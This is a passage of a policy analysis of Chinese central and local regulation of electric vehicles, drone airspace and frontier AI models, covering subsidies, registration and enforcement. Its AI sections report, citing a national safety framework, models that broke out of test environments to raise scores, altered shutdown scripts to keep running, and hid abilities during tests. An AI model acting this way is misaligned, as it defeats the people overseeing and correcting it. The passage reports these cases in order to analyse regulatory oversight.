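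Lu and Ma offer a different objection to the idea that central planners built the industry. The centre's rules favoured large state-owned companies and made it hard for new ones to enter. By 2019 only 12 of the roughly 100 companies trying to make electric vehicles had both of the required approvals. NIO, now one of the best-known private manufacturers, got round the rules by using the licence of JAC, a struggling state-owned carmaker in Hefei. The industry ministry tolerated the arrangement after a think tank of former officials and executives lobbied for it. Strict enforcement would have delayed NIO, one of the policy's biggest successes.

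Hefei's government later invested 7 billion yuan in NIO when its share price was very low, according to Lu and Ma (CSIS gives 5 billion). The stake more than doubled in value within months, and other cities copied the approach, which became known as the "Hefei Model". But Rugao, a county in Jiangsu, put 6.6 billion yuan into Sailin, a company that made almost no cars, without properly checking its investors or technology. Hefei's gains had more influence on other cities' decisions to invest than Rugao's failure did.

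### Too many factories

CSIS counted about 200 electric vehicle producers in 2024, few of them profitable. Their factories could make far more cars than Chinese customers wanted, so they cut prices and exported more. Battery makers also had excess capacity, using less than 40% of their cell production capacity in 2023.

Cities add to overcapacity because each one judges a factory by the jobs and tax revenue it brings to that city. Once a city has invested, it has a reason to keep a failing company in business. "The biggest subsidy is the impossibility of failure," Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Radio Free Asia for an article on the 2016 fraud.

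The State Council tried to restrain local governments with its binding Fair Competition Review Regulations, in force since 1 August 2024. Officials must now check a new policy for effects on competition before they issue it. Unless a law or the State Council allows it, they may not give particular companies tax breaks or selective subsidies, or discriminate against goods from other places. A voucher open to every firm in a district is easier to defend under these rules than a special deal with one carmaker.

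However, enforcement is likely to be weaker than the written rules. A city's own market regulator reviews the city's policies together with the department that drafted them. That regulator depends on the city's leaders, much as the county cyberspace office had to answer to the local Party committee. Complaints from companies elsewhere and checks from higher levels may catch some of the worst cases, but usually after the city has spent the money.

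In 2025 the central government also turned against the price war. According to Lu and Ma, central leaders warned local governments not to launch electric vehicle projects blindly. In June, major carmakers promised to pay their suppliers within 60 days, because slow payment had helped them finance price cuts. In December the market regulator published draft guidance that warned carmakers against selling below cost to drive out competitors.

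These measures mainly address how companies behave, not why there are so many of them. In July 2026 Lu and Ma still called overcapacity chronic. The government has also been cutting its own support. National cash subsidies for buyers ended after 2022, according to *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026), and from January 2026 buyers had to pay half the purchase tax. These cuts should drive some weak companies out of the market, unless their home cities rescue them.

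### Safety rules after the subsidies

When the cash subsidies ended, the government lost its easiest way to set requirements for cars. Meanwhile, manufacturers were competing on software that steers and brakes for the driver, which the old catalogue had not covered.

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using such software hit a barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, and three students died. The driver had only seconds to take over after the system's warning. The following month the industry ministry told carmakers to test these functions thoroughly, explain their limits and stop exaggerating what they could do. Names that suggested a car could drive itself soon became rarer in advertising. In September the ministry published a draft compulsory safety standard for driver-assistance systems.

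The ministry has more power through vehicle approval than it had through subsidies, because a company cannot legally sell a car in China without its approval. A compulsory standard covers every new model, including those that no government subsidises. The ministry's compulsory battery standard, in force since July 2026, requires that a pack neither burn nor explode for at least two hours after one of its cells overheats. Nine years earlier, the ministry had helped to waive the nail test for subsidised vehicles. It uses similar licensing powers over phones with built-in AI agents.

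Product approval also reduces the role of local governments, but does not eliminate it. In December 2025 the ministry gave its first approvals for cars that can take full control in limited conditions, with the driver ready to step in. It approved a BAIC car for certain roads in Beijing and a Changan car for certain roads in Chongqing, each company's home city. This may only mean that the companies had done most of their testing there, but a company from elsewhere would reasonably want to know how easily it could get access to the same roads.

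## Drones and the control of airspace

A company that wants to deliver parcels by drone in China needs permission to operate and, in most built-up areas, permission to use the airspace along its route. A drone that weighs more than 25 kg at take-off also needs a certificate. City governments cannot grant any of these, but they have still spent heavily on the "low-altitude economy", the Chinese term for business that uses airspace near the ground. It covers drone delivery, crop spraying, power-line inspection, sightseeing flights and eVTOLs, which are electric aircraft that take off vertically and may one day work as air taxis.

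### Why cities took it up

The State Council and the Party's Central Committee mentioned the low-altitude economy in a transport plan in 2021, and central leaders named it a strategic emerging industry in December 2023. In March 2024 the premier's work report listed it among the country's "new growth engines".

Local governments responded quickly. *中国低空经济政策演进及区域差异* (Du, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searched official websites and found 24 provincial and 81 city documents devoted to the low-altitude economy as of 20 February 2025. The city documents came from 62 cities, including 19 of the 20 with the largest economies, while six poorer provinces and regions in the west had no provincial or city policy. Many of the policies resembled one another and had little connection to local strengths, much as Fang and colleagues found for industrial policy in general. The central government had not yet published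 a national plan for the cities to adapt, and the NDRC set up a department for the low-altitude economy only in December 2024.

Shenzhen published draft incentives in August 2023, before the work report, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils incentives for low-altitude economy* (2023). The city had more to gain than most because its 1,500 or more drone companies produced 75 billion yuan of output in 2022, or 70% of the national total, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

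### Paying by the flight and by the certificate

The table compares the terms in Shenzhen Government Online's *Several Measures to Support the High-quality Development of the Low-altitude Economy* (2024) with those set by the city governments of Hefei (June 2024) and Chongqing (November 2025). The last row applies each city's rules to a hypothetical company that opens one new route for small drones and makes 25,000 one-way flights on it in the first year.

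| | Shenzhen | Hefei | Chongqing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award per certified model | 15 million yuan for an eVTOL, 5 million for a large drone, 3 million for a medium one | The same | None listed |
| Small-drone delivery | 200,000 yuan per new route with over 5,000 flights a year; 400,000 per further 20,000 flights | 30 yuan per flight, if over 500 a year | 50,000 yuan per new route with at least 1,000 round trips a year |
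| Yearly limit per company for delivery | 20 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
| Invented company receives | 600,000 yuan | 750,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan |

Hefei's subsidies work out to 30 yuan a flight, Shenzhen's to 24 and Chongqing's to 2. Those in Hefei and Shenzhen could cover a good part of the cost of a short delivery. Hefei also offers eVTOL operators 200 yuan per passenger for each trip within the city, up to half of the operator's operating costs for the previous year.

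Wenzhou, a coastal city in Zhejiang, proposed the same certificate awards of 15, 5 and 3 million yuan in its own draft. Districts add to these awards. Nanshan, a Shenzhen district, offers up to 7.5 million yuan for the three certificates that an eVTOL needs, so a company there might collect 22.5 million yuan for one model. Certificates are convenient for a city to reward because the civil aviation regulator has already done the checking.

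Shenzhen checks flights more closely than it used to check buses. According to the claim guide from 深圳市交通运输局, the city's transport bureau, a flight counts only if the company already had its operating certificate and flew within the approved airspace or route. The company must list the time, order number and load of every flight, and the operator of the city's flight-management system supplies data to check the totals. A company loses its subsidy for the year if it is mainly responsible for a fatal accident. It could still inflate its totals with pointless deliveries, but it would also have to invent the orders. Longgang's OpenClaw voucher had no comparable rules.

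The subsidies have been slow to arrive. Shenzhen's transport bureau did not start accepting claims for flights made in December 2023 and in 2024 until 30 December 2025. A delay of up to two years means the subsidy does little to help a new company through its early months, though the prospect of receiving it may persuade investors to fund the company.

### Who can open the sky

The main rules are the Interim Regulations on the Management of Unmanned Aircraft Flights, in force since 1 January 2024. Xi Jinping signed them as chairman of the Central Military Commission, alongside the premier. His signature reflects the military's leading role in Chinese airspace. The regulations put a national air traffic body in charge of drone flights and define the air traffic authorities below it as units within the military and the civil aviation administration.

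The air traffic authorities draw the map of where drones need permission, and city governments publish it. All airspace more than 120 metres above the ground is controlled, as is the space over and around airports, borders, military sites, power stations, ports, motorways and much else. Anyone who wants to fly in controlled airspace must apply by noon the day before the flight, and the authorities must answer by nine that evening. Companies with regular flights in a fixed area can apply for long-term approval and then file their plans a day ahead.

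Outside the controlled areas, drones of up to 25 kg can fly without an application. A company must still apply if its drone drops goods, flies over a crowd, relays its control signal through mobile phone masts or flies in a swarm. Delivery companies therefore often need approval even in open airspace.

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) certifies medium and large drones, licenses pilots of any drone above 7 kg, and assesses companies before they may operate. A company that flies drones without an operating certificate can be fined between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan.

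The rules for farm drones are much lighter. A crop-spraying drone of up to 150 kg that stays below 30 metres over farmland needs no operating certificate or flight application, and its pilot trains with the manufacturer. The authorities could allow this because a crash in a rice field seldom hurts anyone. Xinhua's *低空经济动态观察* (2026) reports that drone teams from Liangping, a rural district of Chongqing, provide sowing, spraying and similar services on more than 3 million mu (200,000 hectares) a year.

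### From registration to the 2026 law

The CAAC introduced real-name registration in 2017, at first only for drones of 250 grams or more. Registration let the authorities identify a drone's owner but not its location. The 2024 regulations require owners of every type of drone to register on a national platform (赵, 2023, *民航局:UOM平台明日上线,所有民用无人机用户须实名登记*). They also require all but the largest drones to broadcast their identity in flight, so that the authorities can tell where they are.

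The regulations also made it easier to fly small drones, which now need permission only in places the authorities have marked. Su Xinlu, a former official of the national air traffic office, called this approach a blacklist. Previously, local rules conflicted with one another and an ordinary owner could hardly complete an application. At a meeting that Huanqiu reported in July 2023, former military and air traffic officials and other specialists said that most unlicensed flights were not malicious and happened because the procedure was too complicated.

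Central authorities have opened more airspace to cities in stages. In 2020 and 2022, the CAAC approved a total of 20 test areas where companies could use more of the airspace than elsewhere. In December 2023, it published an airspace classification with two uncontrolled classes, the first in China. Since 1 February 2026, operators have been able to fly small drones over about 46% of Shanghai's urban area without applying first, according to *Shanghai to implement new drone regulations* (Shanghai Municipal People's Government, 2026).

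The revised Civil Aviation Law took effect on 1 July 2026. CTILS's *China's Civil Aviation Law Revisions for Low-Altitude Economy* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, highlights Article 74, which now requires whoever divides up the airspace to consider the needs of the low-altitude economy alongside civil aviation, national defence and the public interest. Provincial governments must draw up plans for the industry as needed, but the law gives them no power over airspace, so they still have to request the routes they plan.

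Accounts differ on how far the law opens airspace. Xinhua says it sets rules for classifying airspace below 300 metres and replaces some approvals with simple filing. The lawyers, who go through the law article by article, mention neither change, and note that separate airspace regulations, in draft since late 2023, had not appeared by February 2026. In August, Dagong (2026), a Chinese credit-rating agency, wrote that the detailed standards for classifying low airspace were still to come. Those standards will matter more to a delivery company than the principle in Article 74.

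In May 2026 the CAAC set up a Low-Altitude Safety Department, which also writes development plans for the industry, according to Caixin's *China Establishes New Agency for the Low-Altitude Economy* (2026). This makes one body responsible for both safety and development, as MIIT is for agents. Two compulsory standards took effect on 1 May, according to Huanqiu. One links a drone's activation to its owner's registration, and the other covers how the drone reports its identity throughout a flight.

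### Beijing's ban

Beijing moved in the opposite direction from Shanghai. *Beijing designated as controlled airspace for drones* (Yang, 2025) reported that the whole city became controlled airspace in August 2025. On 27 March 2026 the city's legislature passed a stricter regulation, which took effect on 1 May. It bans the sale and rental of drones, forbids people to bring drones or their core components into the city and limits where they can be stored. Caixin's *Beijing to Impose Sweeping Drone Sales Ban From May 1* (2026) calls Beijing the first Chinese city to go this far.

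Some reports overstated the ban. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) opened by reporting that Beijing was banning all drones, but it also listed exceptions for universities, research institutes and public safety. Owners who had registered before 1 May may still take their drones in and out of the city, according to AFP's *China to ban drone sales in capital over security fears* (2026), and all owners had three months to register with the local police. *Beijing approves new drone regulations* (Wang, 2026) reported that the city also planned zones for research, education and industrial testing. Outdoor flights need approval, as they had since the previous August.

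The new element was control over possession. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in UAS Vision's *Beijing Bans Drone Sales as Rest of World Buys Chinese Drones*, called it a preventive approach that covers sale, transport and storage as well as use. She linked it to rules and enforcement that had been "uneven or unclear". The city would have had less need to stop people buying drones if police could reliably catch unlicensed flights.

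A city government wrote this ban, so promotion does not always come from local governments and control from the centre. Beijing's leaders would be held responsible for a drone over a state event, a risk that Hefei's leaders do not face. In the earlier model, their k is close to 1, and they feared a loss too large for any delivery business to make up.

### What the counts show

China had over 1.26 million registered drones at the end of 2023, according to Xinhua's *China had over 1.26 mln UAVs by end of 2023* (2024), and over 2 million in 2024. LatestLY, a weak source, reports over 3 million at the end of 2025. From 2023 to 2024, the number of registered drones rose by nearly 60%, while recorded flight hours rose by about 13%, from over 23 million to over 26 million. The average flight time per registered drone therefore fell from about 18 hours to 13.

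Part of the jump in registrations probably came from the rules themselves, which required owners to register even the smallest drones from January 2024. Many of these are toys that owners rarely fly. Flight hours are a better measure of activity, though they cover only the flights in the CAAC's statistics. Neither figure is evidence that the 2024 regulations stopped the industry's growth.

There are fewer commercial routes than the number of local plans would suggest, and they are very unevenly distributed. Du and colleagues report that Wuhan had 24 approved low-altitude routes, eight of them for passengers, and that the whole of Anhui, Hefei's province, had 27 temporary routes in March 2025. By November 2026 Putuo, an island district of Zhoushan, had 33 delivery routes with about 38 flights a day in total, or roughly one per route, according to Xinhua. The food-delivery company Meituan had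 more than 50 routes in Shenzhen and had completed over 1.4 million deliveries. An average Putuo route would fall far short of the 5,000 flights a year that Shenzhen requires for its award. The routes are still useful, since drones carry 15% of the catch that leaves Putuo's islands.

The planning commission of Huainan, a smaller city in Anhui, drafted a plan (淮南市发展改革委, *淮南市加快培育发展低空经济实施方案（2024—2027年）*) that aimed for 10 billion yuan of yearly output from the low-altitude economy by 2027, along with more than ten drone routes and about 3,000 commercial drone flights. Even if each flight earned 1,000 yuan, flying would bring in 3 million yuan, or 0.03% of the output target. Nearly all the rest would have to come from factories and services on the ground.

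Enforcement is the hardest part to measure because no national count of penalties for unlicensed flights has surfaced. Zhang's *New regulations spark questions from drone enthusiasts* reports that, soon after the regulations took effect, many hobbyists received text messages telling them they had broken the rules. The authorities could evidently identify some flights and their owners, although the recipients often did not know what they had done wrong. Flying a small drone in controlled airspace without approval carries a fine of up to 500 yuan. In serious cases, the fine can reach 10,000 yuan and the police confiscate the drone. Unlicensed flights continued, including one in 2025 that delayed airliners, according to a Huanqiu commentary on the new aviation law.

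### How prior control shapes the subsidies

A platform that wanted to lend money or a firm that wanted an AI agent could start before dealing with regulators. A delivery company that did this with drones would lose its licence, its aircraft and its subsidy. Chongqing pays only for routes that both the military and the civil aviation authorities have approved, and Hefei only for those with civil aviation approval. Local governments therefore cannot pay the subsidy before the security decision, and nobody in Beijing has to police it. Longgang could pay for OpenClaw without asking anyone, and it is less clear whether frontier AI has any control point that works like airspace.

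Local governments cannot buy access to airspace, so they spend on things that do not require it. According to a count cited by Dagong, 58 low-altitude projects had received 8.075 billion yuan from special-purpose local government bonds by May 2026, mostly for industrial parks, landing sites and flight-service systems. More than a hundred local state-owned companies had registered low-altitude businesses. One of them, in the small Zhejiang city of Pinghu, had flown 4,128 patrols for government departments. The local government there was its own customer, so it did not have to wait for private demand.

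The timing also fits. A national reform of low-altitude airspace began in 2010, but the wave of local packages came only after the CAAC had created uncontrolled airspace and the interim regulations had taken effect. The premier's work report came within the same few months, so it is impossible to say whether the cities were responding to the report or to the airspace changes. Shenzhen started earlier, which suggests that an existing industry was reason enough for some cities.

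### Delays and idle landing sites

Critics argue that slow approvals leave this investment idle. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers quote Chinese researchers who found that the approval process in cities was complex and slow, and seriously hindered commercial use. In Guangdong, the province with the most low-altitude companies, only 40% of the airspace was suitable for low-altitude flights, and only 25% of it overlapped with the areas where demand was concentrated. Landing sites built outside those areas may earn nothing.

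This criticism has some force because the air traffic authorities collect no taxes from a new route and would take the blame for a collision, so they have reason to refuse flights that would benefit the country. Districts have the opposite bias, towards approving too much. The formal deadlines are short, and a company that applies at noon has its answer by nine that evening. The delay more likely comes from getting a route or an area approved for regular use and, for eVTOLs, from certification, which the lawyers describe as case by case, long and expensive.

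The carmaker GAC's flying-car business shows the risk companies take when they build factories before their aircraft are certified. It finished a factory in Guangzhou in May 2026 and has letters of intent for nearly 2,000 aircraft, worth over 3.3 billion yuan, according to Xinhua. It did not expect its certificate until the end of the year. If the certificate comes late, the factory will stand idle, and customers can usually withdraw from letters of intent.

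Those who put safety first reply that a mistake over a crowded city could do far more harm than an idle factory. China Economic Review's *The low-altitude economy* (2026) describes flying taxis as always a few years away, partly because of the danger of a single drone falling into a crowd. Such an accident would probably set back the whole industry, including companies with good records, while an idle landing site can still open later.

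Cities also chose to build landing sites before they had routes. Xinhua's research institute, otherwise enthusiastic, warned in November against duplicated construction and idle facilities, and urged local governments to share what they build. Faster approvals would fill some of the empty sites, but 62 cities with similar plans would still be competing for the same few operators.

Nobody knows how much money the delays have wasted, because there are no published figures on how many flight applications the air traffic authorities refuse or how many landing sites stand unused. The national platform that has handled flight applications since 2024 should have the refusal figures. Publishing them by province would show whether Guangdong's companies are held back by a lack of flight permission or a lack of customers.

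## Frontier models: central registration and local money

A company in China must register a chatbot with CAC before offering it to the public. By 31 October 2026 CAC had registered 1,245 generative AI services, according to its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Registration is the central government's strongest control over frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models. But it applies only when a company launches a public service, and by then the company may have spent months training the model and using it internally, often with local subsidies.

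### How registration works

The rule comes from the Interim Measures on generative AI, which CAC issued with six other bodies in 2023. Under Article 17, a provider needs a safety assessment and must file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise people. The measures define neither phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice the rule covers every AI service open to the public, including image generators and the interfaces (APIs) through which other software uses a model.

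The procedure starts at the provincial office of the CAC. A guide hosted by Guangzhou's industry bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out six steps. The company asks the office for a form, prepares its documents and assesses its own model. It then submits a file that includes the safety assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also supplies test accounts, including one without the extra content filters, so that officials can see what the model produces by itself.

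The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it finds a problem, the company changes the model and submits it again. Once the office is satisfied, it sends the file to CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents and the technology again. A company that passes gets a registration number to display in its product. If it fails, it has to start again. The guide gives no deadline for either review, so CAC can delay a launch by reviewing slowly.

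An app that only calls a registered model through an API follows a shorter procedure at the local office and needs no safety assessment report. CAC counted 955 of these apps by the end of October.

The registration procedure has a weaker legal basis than it appears to. Under the older rules on algorithm filing, which the measures refer to, a provider may file up to ten working days after it starts the service. In practice, officials require approval before launch. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the rounds of consultation and testing at local offices. A company that objected would have trouble reaching customers. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked permits, according to the law firm Han Kun. Some stores now ask for a registration number before they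 list an AI app.

### What the tests measure

A national standard in force since November 2025 requires that at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers contain none of 31 listed kinds of risk, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. Companies must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. The model must refuse obviously extreme requests and answer everything else, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses anything difficult.

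A pass mark of this kind works for offensive or illegal text, where each bad answer does limited harm, but it works poorly for rare, serious failures. If officials added attempts to disable a shutdown command to the list of risks, a model that did this once in a thousand runs would score 99.9% and pass. The score also measures a model's answers to questions, which are weak evidence of what an agent built on the model will do with a company's passwords.

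CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter demands while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's centre for data and technology, acknowledged in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that regular professional testing was still missing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

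Staff time is probably part of the difficulty. CAC registered 133 services in September and October 2026, about two a day including weekends and the October holiday. It would need a large team to examine each one closely. Pi and colleagues also question whether the authorities can verify the detailed material they receive.

Models also change after they pass. Providers must report changes to their registered information within ten working days, but CAC's notice lists only one such change in those two months, among more than 1,200 services. Either most model updates do not count as such changes or companies are not reporting them. DeepSeek had only two entries in the separate register of algorithms by November 2025, although it had released several generations of models. Registration therefore seems to cover a service more than any particular version of its model.

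### What registration misses

Article 2 of the measures contains the largest exemption, which covers organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. CAC's first draft had no such clause. Han Kun wrote in 2023 that the agencies added it after public comments, and that it greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models. It also reassured firms that wanted to use AI to make their own staff more productive.

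That was a reasonable choice when the main worry was what chatbots might say to the public. It leaves a serious gap for frontier models, because some of the worst failures could happen inside the laboratory. *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026), an AI safety framework from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, describes models that broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. A model that did this in a Chinese laboratory would not yet have needed registration.

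Sales to businesses are harder to classify. A company that offers its model through an API counts as a provider under the measures, but the measures do not specify when a business customer is part of "the public". If a developer installs a model on a bank's own servers and only the bank's staff use it, Article 2 appears to exempt both the developer and the bank. The bank must still follow financial rules and the laws on data and personal information, but these govern how it handles customers' records and contain little about what the model can do.

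Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and several Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download. CAC can act against the developer's own chatbot but has no practical way to retrieve the downloaded copies. TC260 warns that users of an open model can remove or weaken its safety mechanisms, and that nobody can send a fix to every copy. Anyone who builds a public chatbot in China on a downloaded model must register the chatbot, but a firm that uses the same model only for its own staff does not have to register.

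OpenClaw further complicates regulation because it has no model of its own. If a user connects it to a registered Chinese model online, every request passes through a company that CAC can regulate. If the model is foreign, Article 20 lets CAC have other organisations block the service or take other technical measures against it. If the user runs both the agent and a downloaded model on an office computer, no company handles the requests, so CAC has none to instruct.

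However, services that run locally are sometimes registered too. Three of those registered in September and October run on the phone itself. Phone companies sell to the public and want to keep their licences, so they have good reason to register.

### Where local money enters

Local governments subsidise several stages of AI development and use, but only some of the payments require registration. Longgang District's AI measures, which took effect on 10 January 2025, subsidise computing, data, registration and adoption. Wuxi's high-tech zone proposed similar support in its draft OpenClaw package of March 2026, according to Huanqiu.

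| Stage | Local money | Central check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Longgang: 30% of computing costs, up to 6 million yuan, and 20% of purchased data, up to 1 million a year. Wuxi: up to 300,000 a year for computing | None under the Interim Measures |
| Public launch | Longgang: up to 500,000 yuan per registered model, 2 million a year per firm. Wuxi: 500,000 per registered industrial model | Provincial tests and a second review by CAC |
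| Use by other firms | Longgang: 30% of spending on model services, up to 2 million a year | The model needs registration or a third-party test |

Longgang does not require registration for its computing subsidy. A firm could therefore train a model partly with district money, use it only internally and never submit it to a regulator.

Local subsidies are too small to determine what a frontier laboratory does. The computing subsidy stops increasing once a firm spends 20 million yuan, so a laboratory that spends 500 million recovers little more than 1%. The 500,000 yuan reward is even smaller relative to the cost of a leading model. Local money matters more to young companies that adapt an existing model for one industry. These companies are unlikely to produce the most dangerous systems.

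The reward can distort such companies' choices. A firm in Longgang reaches the yearly limit by registering four models, so it gains from splitting one good model into four narrow ones. Wuxi rewards models for tasks such as inspecting factory products and predicting machine failures. A model that only a factory's engineers use would normally be exempt under Article 2, but to collect the money, its developer has to put it through tests designed largely to catch illegal or harmful text. The zone was probably using registration as a mark of quality because it had no better one, and the extra work for CAC's reviewers does little for public safety.

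### Does the reward make officials too eager?

These rewards arguably bring local and central interests together. The district pays after CAC has approved the model, so it cannot take credit for a model that fails, and the firm has a reason to seek approval early. By subsidising customers of registered models, Longgang also makes registration commercially valuable, much as the national catalogue did for electric cars. Pi and colleagues describe registration as a tool of industrial policy as well as a condition of market entry, and cite a Shenzhen subsidy of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

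Local officials may help weak models pass the safety review. The provincial CAC office runs the first test, while the district pays the reward. But the province also wants successful AI companies, and its officials may find it awkward to hold up a firm that their colleagues are courting. In Guangzhou, even the guide to passing a safety review comes from the bureau responsible for industrial growth. Such coaching can make a model safer, or it can teach a company to do well on the known questions.

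CAC's second review is the main protection against this. A bad model has to pass review in Beijing as well as in the province, and a provincial office would look incompetent if CAC kept returning its files. Neither the local registration of peer-to-peer platforms nor the local confirmation of electric bus sales had a second check on every case. The second review would be much weaker if CAC relied mostly on the province's test results, and the published procedure does not make clear how much it relies on them. CAC could answer the question by publishing how many files it rejects from each province.

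Third-party tests are not protected from local money in the way central registration is. Longgang's 2025 measures accept a third-party test in place of registration when a firm claims subsidies for model services. They also offer up to 4 million yuan to companies that build shared technical platforms, whose services can include model evaluation. The district might therefore fund a company whose tests help firms qualify for its other subsidies. Nothing published shows that this has happened, but a rule barring subsidised testers from certifying subsidised models would prevent it.

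### Idle computing and the economic brake

The central government has also tried to slow local AI spending because it causes waste. At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The following month the NDRC promised to prevent disorderly competition in AI and encouraged provinces to build on their own strengths. The message to officials was clear, but neither statement set a spending limit or named a province that should stop.

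Reuters reported in July 2025 that local governments had backed more data centres than customers needed, that the centres were running at only about 20% to 30% of capacity, and that the central government was planning a network to sell the surplus computing power. Demand from agents such as OpenClaw may since have used some of that surplus.

China's leading laboratories can be short of computing even while local centres sit idle. Training a frontier model takes thousands of fast chips, closely connected and usually of the same type. Ten half-empty centres in ten cities cannot easily do this, though they can run finished models. A district with an idle centre therefore has a stronger motive to subsidise the use of AI than to support a frontier training run. Longgang's measures pursue both aims through a computing pool, which the district fills by renting capacity, building its own and matching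 supply with demand.

If provinces take Xi's question seriously, the first projects cut should be duplicates in places with few AI companies. That would save money but do very little to restrain frontier model development, because the developers able to build these models work in cities such as Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, whose projects have the best claim to continue.

### Safety policy for the most capable models

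Central bodies now write openly about losing control of AI. TC260 published the third version of its safety framework on 14 September 2026, following versions in 2024 and 2025, and wrote it under CAC's guidance. The framework warns that AI has begun to speed up its own progress by improving itself, and that humans may be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of that progress. Its examples include models that altered a shutdown script to keep working and models that hid their abilities when they recognised a test.

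TC260's framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. It would match precautions to a system's uses, level of intelligence and scale of deployment, and it offers guidelines for research and development as well as finished products. These measures are much broader than registration. The framework also describes promoting innovation as the first priority, which suggests that it is not a plan to slow frontier research.

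Companies do not have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News for *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it is guidance, but that regulators can use it to judge companies. A developer that ignored it and then had an accident would be in a poor position.

In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further and raised the possibility that runaway AI improvement could endanger human survival. Its publication there suggests that the subject has reached senior levels of the Party. The essay does not give agencies new powers or impose new duties on companies.

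The amended Cybersecurity Law is binding, but its AI provisions are general. The amendments took effect on 1 January 2026 and raised fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, according to Huanqiu. It also supports the use of AI to improve cybersecurity. The article assigns these tasks to the state and does not require developers to test models for dangerous abilities or report incidents.

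China has no comprehensive AI law. The justice minister promised faster research on AI legislation in March 2026, and on 31 July the NDRC said it would speed up the AI Law, according to Sina's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Caixin reported that on 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, again promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Wang also announced safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. Officials have promised to move faster three times in eight months without publishing a draft or a date, which suggests that the agencies still disagree about something or that the law was never very urgent.

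The phrase "life cycle" could matter a great deal for frontier models. The standards would close the gap that Article 2 leaves if they cover training and internal testing and the law makes them compulsory, but not if they only add more checks at launch.

At the same press conference, Wang promoted wider use of AI. According to Caijing's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系* (2026), the NDRC wants to begin with dirty and dangerous jobs such as mining and disaster relief. It is also building test centres for manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare, the article reports. Wang also called AI safety a problem that no single company or country can solve, and urged governments to share warnings about vulnerabilities, as Sina reported.

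| Text | Status | What it adds for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Registration of public services, inspection, possible suspension |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Binding | Higher fines; a general duty on the state to supervise AI risks |
| National safety standard (2025) | Recommended, but used in registration | The 90% pass mark and rules on training data |
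| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Loss of control, self-improvement and open models named as risks |
| NDRC plans of November 2026 | Statement | Life-cycle standards and an AI law still to come |
| *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 | Statement | A warning about human survival |

The number of AI regulations in China is a misleading guide to how much regulation binds frontier developers. Chinese authorities have written about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). But the examples it gives are largely guidelines for using AI in fields such as education, commerce and health.

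### Who could order a pause

CAC has the clearest power to stop a frontier model that is already open to the public. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, the responsible authorities can inspect a service and require its provider to explain the sources and scale of its training data and how its algorithm works. Under Article 21, the authorities penalize a provider that breaks the measures under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. If those laws don't cover the violation, the authorities can order the provider to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

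Article 21 gives the power to suspend a service to "the responsible authorities", acting within their own duties, so the industry ministry or the police could also use it. CAC is the most likely to act because it holds the registration and has already tested the model. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, so suspending one of the most popular services would disrupt many users, and officials would hesitate to do it without strong evidence.

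CAC can suspend a service only if the rules have been breached, and those rules mostly concern content, data and users' rights. It would therefore have weaker legal grounds to act against a model that gave lawful answers but had become very good at breaking into computers than against one that insulted the state. Suspension also applies only to the service, and nothing in the measures lets CAC order a laboratory to stop training a model, stop using it internally or delete its weights.

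Other agencies have only partial powers. MIIT can keep a phone with a built-in agent off the market, and the office that reviews foreign investment can block a takeover, as it did with Manus. The May 2026 opinions provide for recalls of faulty agents in sensitive sectors but set no penalties. None of these gives an agency a clear basis for recalling a general-purpose model, and recalling published weights would fail in practice even if the law allowed it.

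The central government might be able to halt a training run in an emergency even without the legal power to do so. A Chinese laboratory would be very unlikely to refuse a direct request from CAC, and large companies have already withdrawn more than the rules required, as ByteDance and Alibaba did when they closed their chatbots' agent functions in July. But officials would first have to know about the dangerous model. The duty to explain a model to inspectors applies only when the model is used in a public service, and the Interim Measures do not require a developer to report what an unreleased model did during testing.

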